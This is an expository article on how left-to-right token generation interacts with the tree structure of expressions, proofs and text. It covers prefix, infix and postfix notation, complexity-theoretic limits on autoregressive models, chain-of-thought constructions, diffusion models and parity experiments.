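# Left-to-right generation and the logical structure of what language models write

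## How a language model writes a tree one token at a time

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses those probabilities to write. Most large models write from left to right, one short piece at a time, and keep each piece once they have written it. But much of what people ask them to write, such as arithmetic expressions, proofs, computer programs and English sentences, has parts inside parts, which a tree describes better than a line does. The order in which someone could work out these parts often differs from their order on the page. For instance, an opening bracket may depend on what follows the closing one. Researchers have studied the problems this mismatch causes, and ways to remove them, in tasks from adding numbers to proving theorems.

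### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model works with tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates it on the string abcababc. The most common pair of neighbours is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol d, which gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede, three tokens in place of eight letters. For English text, the procedure starts with roughly a hundred letters, digits and punctuation marks and ends with a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Most common words are then a single token, while rare words and long numbers usually break into several. In the examples below, every digit, operator and bracket counts as one token.

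The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure then picks one, either by taking the most probable token or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A model that writes this way, with each token depending on those before it, is called autoregressive.

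The mathematics behind this is the chain rule of probability. Let x stand for a text of n tokens, x_1 to x_n. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(x_1 … x_n) = p(x_n | x_1 … x_{n−1}) · p(x_1 … x_{n−1}).

The last factor is the probability of a text one token shorter, so the same step applies to it, and then to what remains, until only the first token is left. The result is

p(x) = ∏ p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}), with i running from 1 to n.

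The probability of the text 3 + 4 is p(3) · p(+ | 3) · p(4 | 3 +). This factorization is exact for any distribution over texts. The only approximation comes from estimating the factors with a neural network, which uses the same parameters at every position. A text can be factored in any order of positions. For two tokens, p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) equals p(x_2) · p(x_1 | x_2). Left to right is therefore a design choice, and it means that each token's factor depends only on the tokens to its left.

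It also means that the model cannot change a token after writing it. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoregressive model's tokens as "never revisited", so an early error remains in the text and can distort everything after it. The model can write a correction later, but the mistake "can only be followed by more text" (Diab, 2026, *Reviser*).

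### One tree, three notations

An expression tree has operators at its inner nodes and numbers at its leaves. This is the tree of (3 + 4) × 2:

```
      ×
     / \
    +   2
   / \
  3   4
```

The × at the top is the root, or main operator. Its children are + and 2, and the children of + are 3 and 4. A node and everything beneath it form a subtree, and each subtree has a value. The subtree rooted at + evaluates to 7, and the whole tree evaluates to 14.

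To put a tree on a line, a writer has to visit its nodes in some order. The three standard traversals all visit the left subtree before the right one and differ only in when they visit the parent. A pre-order traversal visits the parent before both subtrees and produces prefix notation. An in-order traversal visits it between them and produces infix notation, which ordinary arithmetic uses. A post-order traversal visits it after both and produces postfix notation. The table shows the output of each traversal, without brackets, for the example and for a second tree in which the multiplication sits under the addition.

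| Notation | Traversal | Tree of (3 + 4) × 2 | Tree of 3 + (4 × 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Pre-order | × + 3 4 2 | + 3 × 4 2 |
| Infix | In-order | 3 + 4 × 2 | 3 + 4 × 2 |
| Postfix | Post-order | 3 4 + 2 × | 3 4 2 × + |

The middle row shows why ordinary arithmetic needs brackets. Two different trees give the same five symbols, 3 + 4 × 2. By convention multiplication comes first, so without brackets the line means the tree on the right, which has the value 11. The tree on the left has to be written (3 + 4) × 2. Prefix and postfix notation need no brackets if each operator takes a fixed number of operands.

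A reader can evaluate the postfix line in one pass because every operator comes after its operands. The reader puts 3 and 4 on a stack, replaces them with 7 at the +, puts 2 on the stack, and replaces 7 and 2 with 14 at the ×. In the prefix line, the × comes first, and the reader can't apply it until the end of the line.

*Generalized Fixed-Depth Prefix and Postfix Symbolic Regression Grammars* (2024), a paper on the automatic search for formulas, notes that prefix notation builds an expression from its root and postfix notation builds it from its leaves. A program that writes prefix from left to right therefore works top-down, writing each node before its children, while a program that writes postfix works bottom-up, writing the children before their parent. The paper adds that a finished postfix expression can still be extended by placing a new root above it, while a finished prefix expression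 can be extended only by changing one of its leaves.

### The missing bracket

Infix notation lies between these two, and it is the one models mostly have to write. Suppose a model has written 3 + 4 and the problem then requires twice the sum. If the model appends × 2, the line reads 3 + 4 × 2, which is 3 + 8, or 11, instead of 14. The × is correct, but the line needed an opening bracket in the first position, where the model wrote 3. The model could still reach 14, for example with 3 + 4 + 3 + 4, but no continuation of 3 + 4 has × as its main operator. In the correct line, ( 3 + 4 ) × 2, the opening bracket comes five tokens before the multiplication that makes it necessary.

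In postfix, the same change causes no problem. The model has written 3 4 +, and appending 2 × gives the expression for 14. In prefix, it has written + 3 4, and the × is missing from the front, just as the bracket was in infix. Postfix fails on other changes, because anything the model appends can only become a right-hand operand. It cannot turn 3 + 4 into 10 − (3 + 4), since the 10 had to come first, and appending 10 − to 3 4 + gives 7 − 10. Infix sometimes needs no bracket, as when + 2 follows 3 × 4. Whether a change causes a problem therefore depends on both the notation and the tree.

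Premature commitment means fixing a token before working out the parts that determine it. Whether an opening bracket is premature also depends on the prompt. If the user asks for the sum of 3 and 4, doubled, everything the bracket depends on is already to its left, and a competent model will write the bracket. The task is harder when the model has to find the expression itself. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target. When their smallest model divided one number by an expression in three others, as in A/(B − C/D), it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the three-number part came first.

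### Dependencies that run up the tree and down it

Values are naturally computed from the leaves up, as in the example so far, because the result of + is needed to compute ×. The nodes, however, can be chosen from the root down. Take the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and the target 14. A sensible solver notices that 14 is 7 × 2, which fixes the root and one leaf and leaves the smaller problem of making 7 out of 3 and 4. The finished tree is the same as before, but here the choice of + depends on the × above it, because without the × there would have been no reason to make 7.

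Compilers, which translate code for a machine, also compute properties of a tree in both directions. Donald Knuth named the two kinds of property in *Semantics of Context-Free Languages* (1968), and computer scientists still use his terms. A program computes a node's synthesized attributes from the bottom up, because they depend on the node's descendants, while it computes inherited attributes from the top down, because they depend on the node's ancestors.

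Knuth's example is the binary number 1101.01, which is 13.25 in decimal. One way to define its value uses three properties of the parts of its tree. The length of a string of digits is synthesized by counting the digits. The scale of a digit, which is the exponent of the power of two it stands for, is inherited because it depends on where the digit sits in the whole number. The leading 1 has scale 3 and is worth 8 only because three more digits follow before the point. The value is also synthesized, as the sum of what the digits are worth, 8 + 4 + 1 + 0.25. To the right of the point, the computation has to go up the tree for the length, down for the scale, and up again for the value.

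Knuth shows that synthesized attributes, which pass information only up the tree, suffice for any definition of this kind, because each node can pass up a description of its entire subtree and the root can compute everything from that. He calls this conclusion "very misleading", since rules without inherited attributes are often much more complicated. His point concerns rules that people write by hand and does not automatically apply to a trained network, but it suggests looking for cases where an awkward order leaves a task possible while making the individual steps much harder.

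### Text order, generation order and dependency order

Text order is the order in which tokens appear on the page, and generation order is the order in which a model fixes them. In an autoregressive model that writes from left to right, the two are the same. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, attribute premature commitment to this coupling. When the required format puts a result before the work that leads to it, the model has to fix the result first.

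A dependency order is any order in which each part comes after the parts needed to work it out. Knuth's paper gives a precise version, in which each attribute in the tree is a point and an arrow runs from one point to another whenever the rule for the second uses the first. If the arrows contain no loop, at least one order follows all of them, and usually several do. The values in (3 + 4) × 2 have eight such orders. The × always comes last and the + always comes after 3 and 4, but the 2 can come anywhere before the ×. The postfix line is one of the eight, but the prefix and infix lines are not.

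Those eight orders apply to evaluating an expression that already exists. When a solver starts from the target 14, the dependencies run differently, and the reasonable order begins with ×. So a text has a dependency order only relative to a task, and a notation that suits a model in one experiment may hinder it in another.

The clash also occurs outside arithmetic. *AutoIndexer* (Ishida, Luong et al., 2026) gives the example of a long document with numbered sections and cross-references. A reference to a later section needs that section's number, which is best settled after most of the document exists. A left-to-right model has to choose the number when it reaches the reference, then make the rest of the document fit.

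### Steps before the answer, and blanks in any order

One remedy is to keep the left-to-right model but have it write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. A model may do this because it is prompted or trained to. In the example, the model might write that 3 + 4 is 7, that 7 × 2 is 14, and that the expression is therefore (3 + 4) × 2. By the time it reaches the opening bracket, it has already written the multiplication, so the bracket's probability can depend on it. The model still generates the text from left to right, but it first writes out the steps with each one after the steps it depends on, an order that the notation of the final expression does not allow.

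A masked diffusion model can generate tokens in any order. It starts from a row of blanks and, at each step, predicts a token for every blank at once, using the tokens already filled in on either side. It keeps a few of these predictions and repeats until no blanks remain. Developers train it to fill in tokens hidden at random in real text, varying the share hidden from almost none to all. The common rule for choosing which predictions to keep is confidence decoding, which keeps the most confident ones first. With seven blanks for (3 + 4) × 2, such a model could place the × and the 2 early and the brackets last.

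Diffusion models are still less common than autoregressive ones, and their freedom to write tokens in any order has limits. A plain masked diffusion model can add a bracket late only if the right position is still blank because, as Ishida and colleagues point out, fixed positions leave no way to insert a token between two others. Tokens filled in the same step may also not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been correct. The plain method also never revises a token it has filled in. Several current systems add revision. LLaDA and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion can turn filled positions back into blanks, and Google's Gemma Diffusion starts from random tokens instead of blanks and can change any of them as it goes. All three work in blocks, of 32, 16 and 256 tokens respectively. They can fill in the tokens within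 a block in any order, but they write the blocks from left to right.

A strictly left-to-right model fixes its tokens in order, but it may work out a token before reaching that token's position. Before writing each token, the model passes the text through many layers of computation, and the intermediate results, which don't appear in the output, can include information about later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found models that represent a word such as "accountant" internally before they write the "an" in front of it, although even large models seldom plan far ahead. The opening bracket in (3 + 4) × 2 poses the same kind of problem, because the multiplication that makes it necessary comes later. The model can base the bracket on the multiplication if it already represents the multiplication internally, but otherwise it has to guess.

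## Writing a product before its factors, and what theory says about order

The chain rule holds for any order of positions, so a model that computed every factor exactly would lose nothing by writing from left to right. But the chain rule doesn't limit how much work computing those factors takes. Trained models predict text better in some orders than in others, and a short program can quickly produce some texts that, as far as anyone knows, no model could reliably write from left to right without notes.

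### Perplexity in different orders

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. They take −ln of the probability the model gave each token and average this over the text to get the loss, in units called nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens each time.

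Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that perplexity does not depend on the order. Let σ be any reordering of the positions 1 to n. Each conditional probability is a quotient of two joint probabilities:

p(x_σ(i) | x_σ(1) … x_σ(i−1)) = p(x_σ(1) … x_σ(i)) / p(x_σ(1) … x_σ(i−1)).

Taking logarithms turns the quotients into differences. When these are added up, every term cancels against its neighbour except the last, which is the logarithm of the probability of all n tokens together. That probability is the same whatever order the tokens came in, so

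perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · ln p(x_1 … x_n)),

and σ has dropped out.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the small example of the 81 equations from 1 × 1 = 01 to 9 × 9 = 81, all equally likely. From left to right, the text 3 × 4 = 12 has probability 1/9 for the 3 and 1/9 for the 4, and the rest is certain, so its total probability is 1/81. From right to left, 12 of the 81 equations end in 2, 4 of those have the product 12, and 1 of those has 4 as its second factor, after which the 3 is certain. Multiplying these probabilities gives 12/81 · 4/12 · 1/4, which is also 1/81. But predicting from right to left requires knowing which pairs of numbers share a product, which a model can memorize when there are only 81 equations.

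On real text, the loss differs slightly between the two directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2 models on the same web pages, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. In English, the models with 405 million parameters had a loss of 2.880 nats forwards and 2.902 backwards, or perplexities of about 17.8 and 18.2. The French losses were 2.788 and 2.862. The forward model had the lower loss in all eight languages of their main comparison. The gap widened with longer contexts and larger models, while the smallest English model, with 5 million parameters, did slightly better backwards.

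Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, in three sizes and three orders: forwards, backwards and scrambled by a fixed rule. The perplexities of forward and backward models on the same passages were correlated at 0.995, with the forward models a little lower. Measured in standard deviations, this difference grew from 0.19 in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. The difference between forward and scrambled models was above 2 at every size. They connect these gaps to attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on earlier tokens. The forward and backward models gave more weight to tokens very near or very far away, and scrambling separates words that belong together.

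They also criticize earlier studies, including that of Papadopoulos and colleagues, for retraining the tokenizer on reversed text, so that the forward and backward models are trained on different tokens. This matters less than it may seem, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used one tokenizer for both directions in their main comparison and retrained it only as a check. Both studies also found a small forward advantage that grew with model size.

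### A product and its factors

The harm from a bad order can be far larger. Suppose a user asks a model to choose two random n-digit primes, p < q, and write only the list [p, q, pq]. With two digits, the list might be [53, 71, 3763]. The model writes p and q digit by digit, and random sampling determines which primes they become. Both factors are then on the page, so the model only has to multiply them to write the product.

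Now suppose the user wants [pq, p, q]. The possible lists contain the same numbers with the same probabilities, but the model has to start with 3763. It might try to pick 53 and 71 internally, multiply them and write the first digit, 3, as a program would. But to write the next digit, the model runs again on the text so far, which contains only the prompt, a bracket and a 3. Other pairs also have products that start with 3, such as 43 and 83, which give 3569, so the text doesn't show which pair was picked. A transformer does reuse intermediate results from earlier positions, but these are fixed functions of the text, so they can't record a random choice that the text doesn't reflect. At best, the model can look for some pair that fits the digits so far. Once all of 3763 is written, only one pair fits, and finding it means factoring 3763.

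Any model that could write [pq, p, q] with the right probabilities, using polynomial work per token (work bounded by a fixed power of the text's length), could also factor any product of two different n-digit primes in polynomial time. Given such a product s, we put it at the start of the list as though the model had written it and let the model continue. Every correct list that starts with s continues with its factors, so the model has to write them. The argument applies to any procedure that writes from left to right and keeps no memory except its text, even one that can loop or flip coins between tokens.

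A model could cheat by memorizing a few thousand products with their factors and writing only those. Every list would be correct, but the lists would be far from random. To see how far, let N be the number of possible lists, a_i the probability that the model starts with the i-th product, and r_i the probability that it then writes the right factors. A correct model gives each list probability 1/N. The overlap between the two distributions is the sum of the smaller of a_i·r_i and 1/N over all lists, and it equals 1 only if they agree completely. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

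overlap ≤ Σ √(a_i · r_i/N) ≤ √(Σ a_i) · √(Σ r_i/N) ≤ √ε,

where ε is the average of the r_i, the model's chance of factoring a randomly chosen product. The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the model can factor one product in a million, the overlap is at most one in a thousand.

A scratchpad removes the problem because the model can write p and q in a hidden chain of thought first. It then writes their product in the list and copies the two primes after it. Each token is either chosen freely, computed by multiplication, or copied. A long random string in the prompt could also help, because the model could derive the same two primes from it again before each token. Lookahead of the kind that Hanna and Ameisen found helps for a similar reason. A model that represents "accountant" before it writes "an" can usually infer "accountant" again from the text once it has written "an".

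Papadopoulos and colleagues tested both orders with a 405-million-parameter GPT-2 and 100 million random pairs of primes below 100,000. The forward model predicted p, then q, then the product with its last digit first. The backward model predicted the product, then q, then p. The table gives the loss on each part in nats, next to the lowest loss any model could reach.

| Part | Lowest possible, factors first | GPT-2, factors first | Lowest possible, product first | GPT-2, product first |
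|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.6 | 22.2 | 17.6 | 30.0 |

With the factors first, the model predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply imperfectly. With the product first, it learned less than one bit about q from the product. Once it had q, it found p almost perfectly, so it had learned to divide but not to factor. An ordinary program can easily factor a ten-digit product by trying every prime below 100,000, so the result only shows what this network learned to do without intermediate steps. The general argument requires much longer numbers.

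For those, it rests on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than a vanishing share of the products of two random n-digit primes. Nobody has proved this. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that for some problems, a computer can check a solution in polynomial time but cannot find one in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in November 2026 that settling P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine" (*VP ≠ VNP*, on the blog Computational Complexity). As of December 2026, nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers, though one for quantum computers has existed in theory since 1994.

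### Texts that are easy to check and hard to continue

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a problem that is at least as hard as factoring. The proof starts from logical formulas such as (A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4). The assignment 1101, which makes every variable true except A3, satisfies this formula. Checking an assignment is quick, but deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

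In the language that Lin and colleagues construct, a text is a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A valid text of length m has weight (1/3)^(m+1), and every other string has weight zero. A computer can find the weight of a finished text just by checking the assignment. Predicting the token after the formula is harder. That token is the value of A1, and the probability that it is 1 must be above zero exactly when some satisfying assignment makes A1 true.

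We could use a model that got this right to decide whether any given formula F is satisfiable. We would give the model the formula "not A1, or F", where A1 is a variable that does not appear in F. This formula always has satisfying assignments, since A1 can be false, but it has one with A1 true exactly when F is satisfiable. The model's probability for a single token, the value of A1, would therefore show whether F is satisfiable.

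More training would not help, because the theorem holds even if the model has a different set of parameters for each text length, found with any amount of data and computation. The number of parameters must grow only polynomially with the length, since a model with exponentially many could store every answer. The theorem also assumes that no solver of this kind exists for NP-complete problems, which complexity theorists write as NP ⊄ P/poly. Lin and colleagues also show that no such model can stay within a constant factor of the correct probabilities, even in a variant where every string has a nonzero probability.

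They also prove that some models that write hidden tokens before their visible text can produce all satisfiable formulas and no others, which an ordinary left-to-right model of polynomial size cannot do under the same assumption. Such a model can write an assignment first and then a formula that the assignment satisfies. The hidden tokens have to come first, as in the scratchpad for the primes, because hidden tokens after the visible text add no power. The drawback is that the probability of a visible text becomes hard to compute, since it requires a sum over all the hidden texts that could have preceded it.

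### Evaluating an expression at once or step by step

Factoring and satisfiability are probably hard for any ordinary computer. Evaluating an arithmetic expression is easy for a computer, but a transformer that has to give the answer immediately may be unable to do it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel, so before each token it can do many operations at once but only a limited number in sequence. Some operations in an expression have to be done in sequence because they depend on the results of others. In (2 + 3) × 4, for example, the multiplication needs the result of the addition.

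Complexity theorists describe the difference using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size that can include majority gates, which test whether more than half of their inputs are true. The class NC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size whose gates each have only a few inputs and whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0.

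Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, study expressions with brackets and the four basic operations, calculated modulo a prime so that every number fits in one token. They prove that if TC0 ≠ NC1, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the model's width, there is a length at which no such transformer can evaluate every expression directly after the equals sign. The proof uses other researchers' earlier result that fixed-depth transformers solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of their internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length. Feng and colleagues add that evaluating expressions is at least as hard as every problem in NC1.

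The same kind of model can succeed if it rewrites the expression one operation at a time. At each step it looks for what Feng and colleagues call a handle, a pair of neighbouring numbers with an operator that is ready to be applied. It replaces the leftmost handle with its value, drops any brackets that now surround a single number, and copies everything else. For example, modulo 97:

```
(3 + 4) × 2 − (1 + 5)
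= 7 × 2 − (1 + 5)
= 14 − (1 + 5)
= 14 − 6
= 8
```

The first line has two handles, 3 + 4 and 1 + 5, and the model takes the left one. The pair 2 − 1 is not a handle because there is a bracket between the minus and the 1. The model can recognize a handle by looking only at the tokens right next to it. For instance, a sum is a handle if it starts the line or follows an opening bracket, and no × or ÷ comes after it. Each step therefore takes a small, fixed amount of computation, and the next step can read the values of finished subtrees from the page. The lines follow a dependency order, from the leaves to the root.

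Feng and colleagues prove that a five-layer transformer of fixed width can do this for expressions up to any chosen length, although its parameter values may grow with that length. An expression with k operators needs k more lines, each of which copies what is left of the expression, so the total length of the text grows roughly with k². Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a chain of thought lets shallow transformers do inherently serial computation that they otherwise could not.

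Feng and colleagues trained three-layer models on the steps for expressions with four to six operators, and these models were almost always right. Models with three to five layers trained to answer directly did much worse, and their accuracy across the study's four tasks was mostly below 60%. A stepwise model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on those with 16 to 18. The theorem does not predict the direct models' failures on such short expressions, because it only guarantees that a direct model fails at some length, which could be far greater. The failures show that these models did not learn a direct method, even where one might exist.

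### The assumptions after autumn 2026

Several old questions in complexity theory were answered in the autumn of 2026, which could affect whether these results still depend on open ones. Gasarch discusses the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). That conjecture concerns which approximations are NP-hard, and it leaves open whether NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he discusses a proof about the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices, which has no direct bearing on TC0 or P/poly.

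The closest of the new results is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November. It shows that computing some polynomials with short definitions takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that circuits restricted to these two operations could be much weaker than circuits of logical gates, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Lin and colleagues assume NP ⊄ P/poly, which would imply P ≠ NP, so their assumption is still unproved. Fortnow does not mention TC0 and NC1, but they are traditional classes too, so VP ≠ VNP does not separate them. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the proof by Feng and colleagues that direct evaluation fails would no longer hold, but their stepwise construction would.

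### Limited context and a small working memory

A model can also fail because the tokens it needs are no longer in its context. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) prove how this happens in artificial languages generated from hidden trees, without any unproved complexity assumption. The root gets a random token, each child gets a token that depends on its parent's, and only the leaves appear in the text. If every node has d children and the tree has h levels below the root, the text has n = d^h tokens. The model writes the leaves from left to right, using only a limited stretch of recent text as context. In the proofs, this stretch is a previous subtree with w levels.

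In one of the languages, every token is +1 or −1. A child copies its parent with probability ρ and otherwise gets a random value. When dρ² is above 1, the root influences the whole text, so the text as a whole tends to lean towards +1 or −1. A model with limited context doesn't maintain this lean across its output, so the variance of the sum of its tokens is too small, by a factor of roughly dρ² for each level of the tree that the context does not cover. Each part of the text looks right by itself, but the parts are inconsistent with each other. Gaitonde and colleagues compare this to a long, ambiguous answer to a yes-or-no question.

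In the other language, the tokens are colours, and a child's colour must differ from its parent's. If d is large enough compared with the number of colours, the leaves of a subtree usually determine the colours of all its hidden nodes. Subtrees written with limited context then put conflicting constraints on their common ancestors. The probability that no valid colouring of the tree fits the whole text approaches 1 as the number of colours grows.

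A small working memory solves both problems. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that a model can reproduce the languages exactly if it keeps notes whose length grows with the logarithm of n, whereas without notes its context must grow in proportion to n. The notes record the hidden tokens on the path from the root to the current leaf and some recent siblings, so the model can generate the tree from the top down while writing the leaves in text order.

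Experiments agreed with the theory. Gaitonde and colleagues tested the language of +1 and −1 with texts of 6,561 leaves and contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. Models with notes came close to the true statistics even with a context of 64 tokens. In the colouring language, models without notes almost never wrote a valid text when their context was small, and models with notes almost always did. The researchers put the right notes into the training data, so the experiments don't show whether a model would devise such notes by itself. The proofs assume that the model writes one subtree at a time, but the trained models behaved similarly while writing one token at a time.

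### Ordinary text

These theorems do not establish how often ordinary text poses such problems. Lin and colleagues construct one language on which left-to-right models fail, and say they do not know whether the same is true of most languages whose texts are easy to check. Feng and colleagues show that a direct model fails on some expressions at some length, but it could still succeed on nearly every expression that people write. Even if some transformer could write a given chain of thought, training will not necessarily produce one that does.

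Measurements on natural language suggest that direction has a small average effect. Predicting text backwards raised the loss by less than 3% in each of the eight languages that Papadopoulos and colleagues compared, while putting the product before its factors raised it by about 35%. They suggest that languages evolved to be easy to learn for people, who also predict forwards, but they tested the mechanism only on artificial strings of bits. The average effect can also be small when the effect on rare but important tokens is large. If one bracket in a thousand tokens depends on a calculation that comes later, a model can get it wrong every time with little effect on its perplexity, although every answer that contains the bracket will be wrong.

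An early token that summarizes later ones does not always cause trouble, either. For example, a model can write a paper's abstract first and then a paper that fits it. The prime list is different because the product allows only one continuation, which is hard to find.

Lin and colleagues also tried to improve left-to-right models on ordinary text. They multiplied a trained model's probability for a text by a learned score for the whole text, which removes the need to compute exact next-token probabilities. This slightly lowered perplexity on all three datasets, which included restaurant reviews and news. The gain may mean that working from left to right makes models slightly worse, but it could also come from the additional network that computes the score.

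## The same expression tree in prefix, infix, postfix and prose

To measure directly how much the order of writing matters, researchers can have models write the same tree in different notations. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the order of the tokens, from extra symbols such as brackets, or from how familiar the notation is. No single notation was best in all three experiments of this kind. Results depend heavily on whether a model has to compute an inner node's label from the parts below it or can choose it from the wording of the task.

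### Labelling a tree with parities

Robert Escriva, who builds distributed systems, posted a small test in February 2026 on his website, under the name rescrv. He gave models a list of numbers and asked for a tree with these numbers at the leaves, in which every inner node shows the parity of the numbers below it. The models had to write the tree in prefix or postfix notation.

Take the list 3, 8, 5, 1, and label each inner node "odd" or "even" according to the sum of the numbers below it:

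```
        odd
       /    \
    odd      even
    / \      / \
   3   8    5   1
```

The sum of 3 and 8 is odd, the sum of 5 and 1 is even, and the sum of all four is 17, which is odd. The table shows what each token depends on when a model writes this tree from left to right.

| Position | Prefix | Depends on | Postfix | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | all four numbers | 3 | copied from the list |
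| 2 | odd | 3 and 8 | 8 | copied from the list |
| 3 | 3 | copied from the list | odd | 3 and 8, just written |
| 4 | 8 | copied from the list | 5 | copied from the list |
| 5 | even | 5 and 1 | 1 | copied from the list |
| 6 | 5 | copied from the list | even | 5 and 1, just written |
| 7 | 1 | copied from the list | odd | the labels at positions 3 and 6 |

The prompt contains all the numbers a model needs to write the first prefix token, but the model has to compute the parity of the whole list before it writes anything. With 16 numbers, that token depends on all 16, while in postfix each label in a binary tree depends on at most two earlier tokens. Having the root label first helps only a little with the rest of the prefix line. The model can work out a right child's label from the labels of its parent and left sibling, but if the parent's label is wrong, a label worked out this way will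 be wrong too.

Escriva tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku. "Thinking" in the table means the model wrote a chain of thought before its answer. Each percentage comes from 300 trials.

| Model | Thinking | Postfix | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | on | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Opus | off | 50.0% | 9.7% |
| Haiku | on | 88.3% | 36.7% |

With 300 trials, chance moves a percentage by at most about six points either way, so it can't explain gaps of 17 to 52 points. Without thinking, Opus got only 9.7% of the prefix trees right. If it had only guessed the root, and had written the rest of the tree as reliably as it wrote whole trees in postfix, it would have been right about 25% of the time, so it probably got other labels near the top wrong as well.

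Thinking lets a model work out the labels from the bottom up and then copy them into the prefix line. This helped Opus a great deal, but it still made mistakes in 18.7% of prefix trials, compared with 1.7% of postfix trials. Its chain of thought may have skipped some labels or rearranged them incorrectly, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

A few lines of code can label such a tree without mistakes, but the task still has a practical use. The same code can turn postfix into prefix, so a developer who needs a prefix tree from a model could ask for postfix and convert it. If the difference between notations came only from the models' familiarity with them, it would probably favour prefix, because programmers have published far more code in Lisp, which puts the operator first, than in postfix languages such as Forth.

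The choice of task is a more serious limit. Parity labels are synthesized attributes in Knuth's sense, meaning that each label depends only on what is below it in the tree, and this is the best case for postfix. If each node had to show its distance from the root, its label would depend on the nodes above it, and prefix would have the more convenient order. The test was also informal, run by one person on two models from one company. A useful control would put the correct labels in the prompt and have the models only arrange them, which would show how much of the gap comes from computing the labels and how much from the notation.

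### Why parity is hard in one pass

Researchers usually study parity on strings of 0s and 1s, where the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. What makes it unusual is its sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function f at a string x, written s_x(f), is the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n:

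as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ s_x(f), with x running over all 2ⁿ strings.

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, the highest possible value. The majority function, which is true when more than half of the bits are 1, is much less sensitive because a single flip can change its value only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity of majority is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

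A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, in which a single bit among many usually has little weight. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) use this in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* to prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. When the last bit is fixed, each earlier bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator of the average and one of two to its denominator. Each average is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. A small network of fixed size then turns these averages into an answer.

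Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the answer depends only on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree in the bits, however long the string is. Kane proved in 2014 that the average sensitivity of each such inequality is at most √n times a power of log n. Flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes whether at least one inequality holds, so the same kind of bound applies to the whole layer. Parity has average sensitivity n, which exceeds the bound once the string is long enough, so one layer cannot compute it. One layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n.

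Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy. However, it marks each position i with the number i/n, which a model that writes from left to right can't do because it doesn't know the final length n. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this and other unrealistic assumptions with a four-layer construction. Large language models have many more layers. Feng and colleagues' theorem about evaluating expressions doesn't rule out parity either, because circuits in TC0 can compute parity.

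So some settings of a transformer's parameters compute parity, but training rarely finds them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by showing that such settings are brittle. They take a transformer T with parameters θ, add a random change Δ of length ρ to the parameters, and measure how much the output changes on average:

L(ρ, n) = E [(T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²],

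where the average is over all strings x of length n and all directions of Δ. If the transformer answers +1 or −1 and is wide enough compared with its depth, then for arbitrarily small ρ and long enough strings, L(ρ, n) is at least about as(T)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the width grows.

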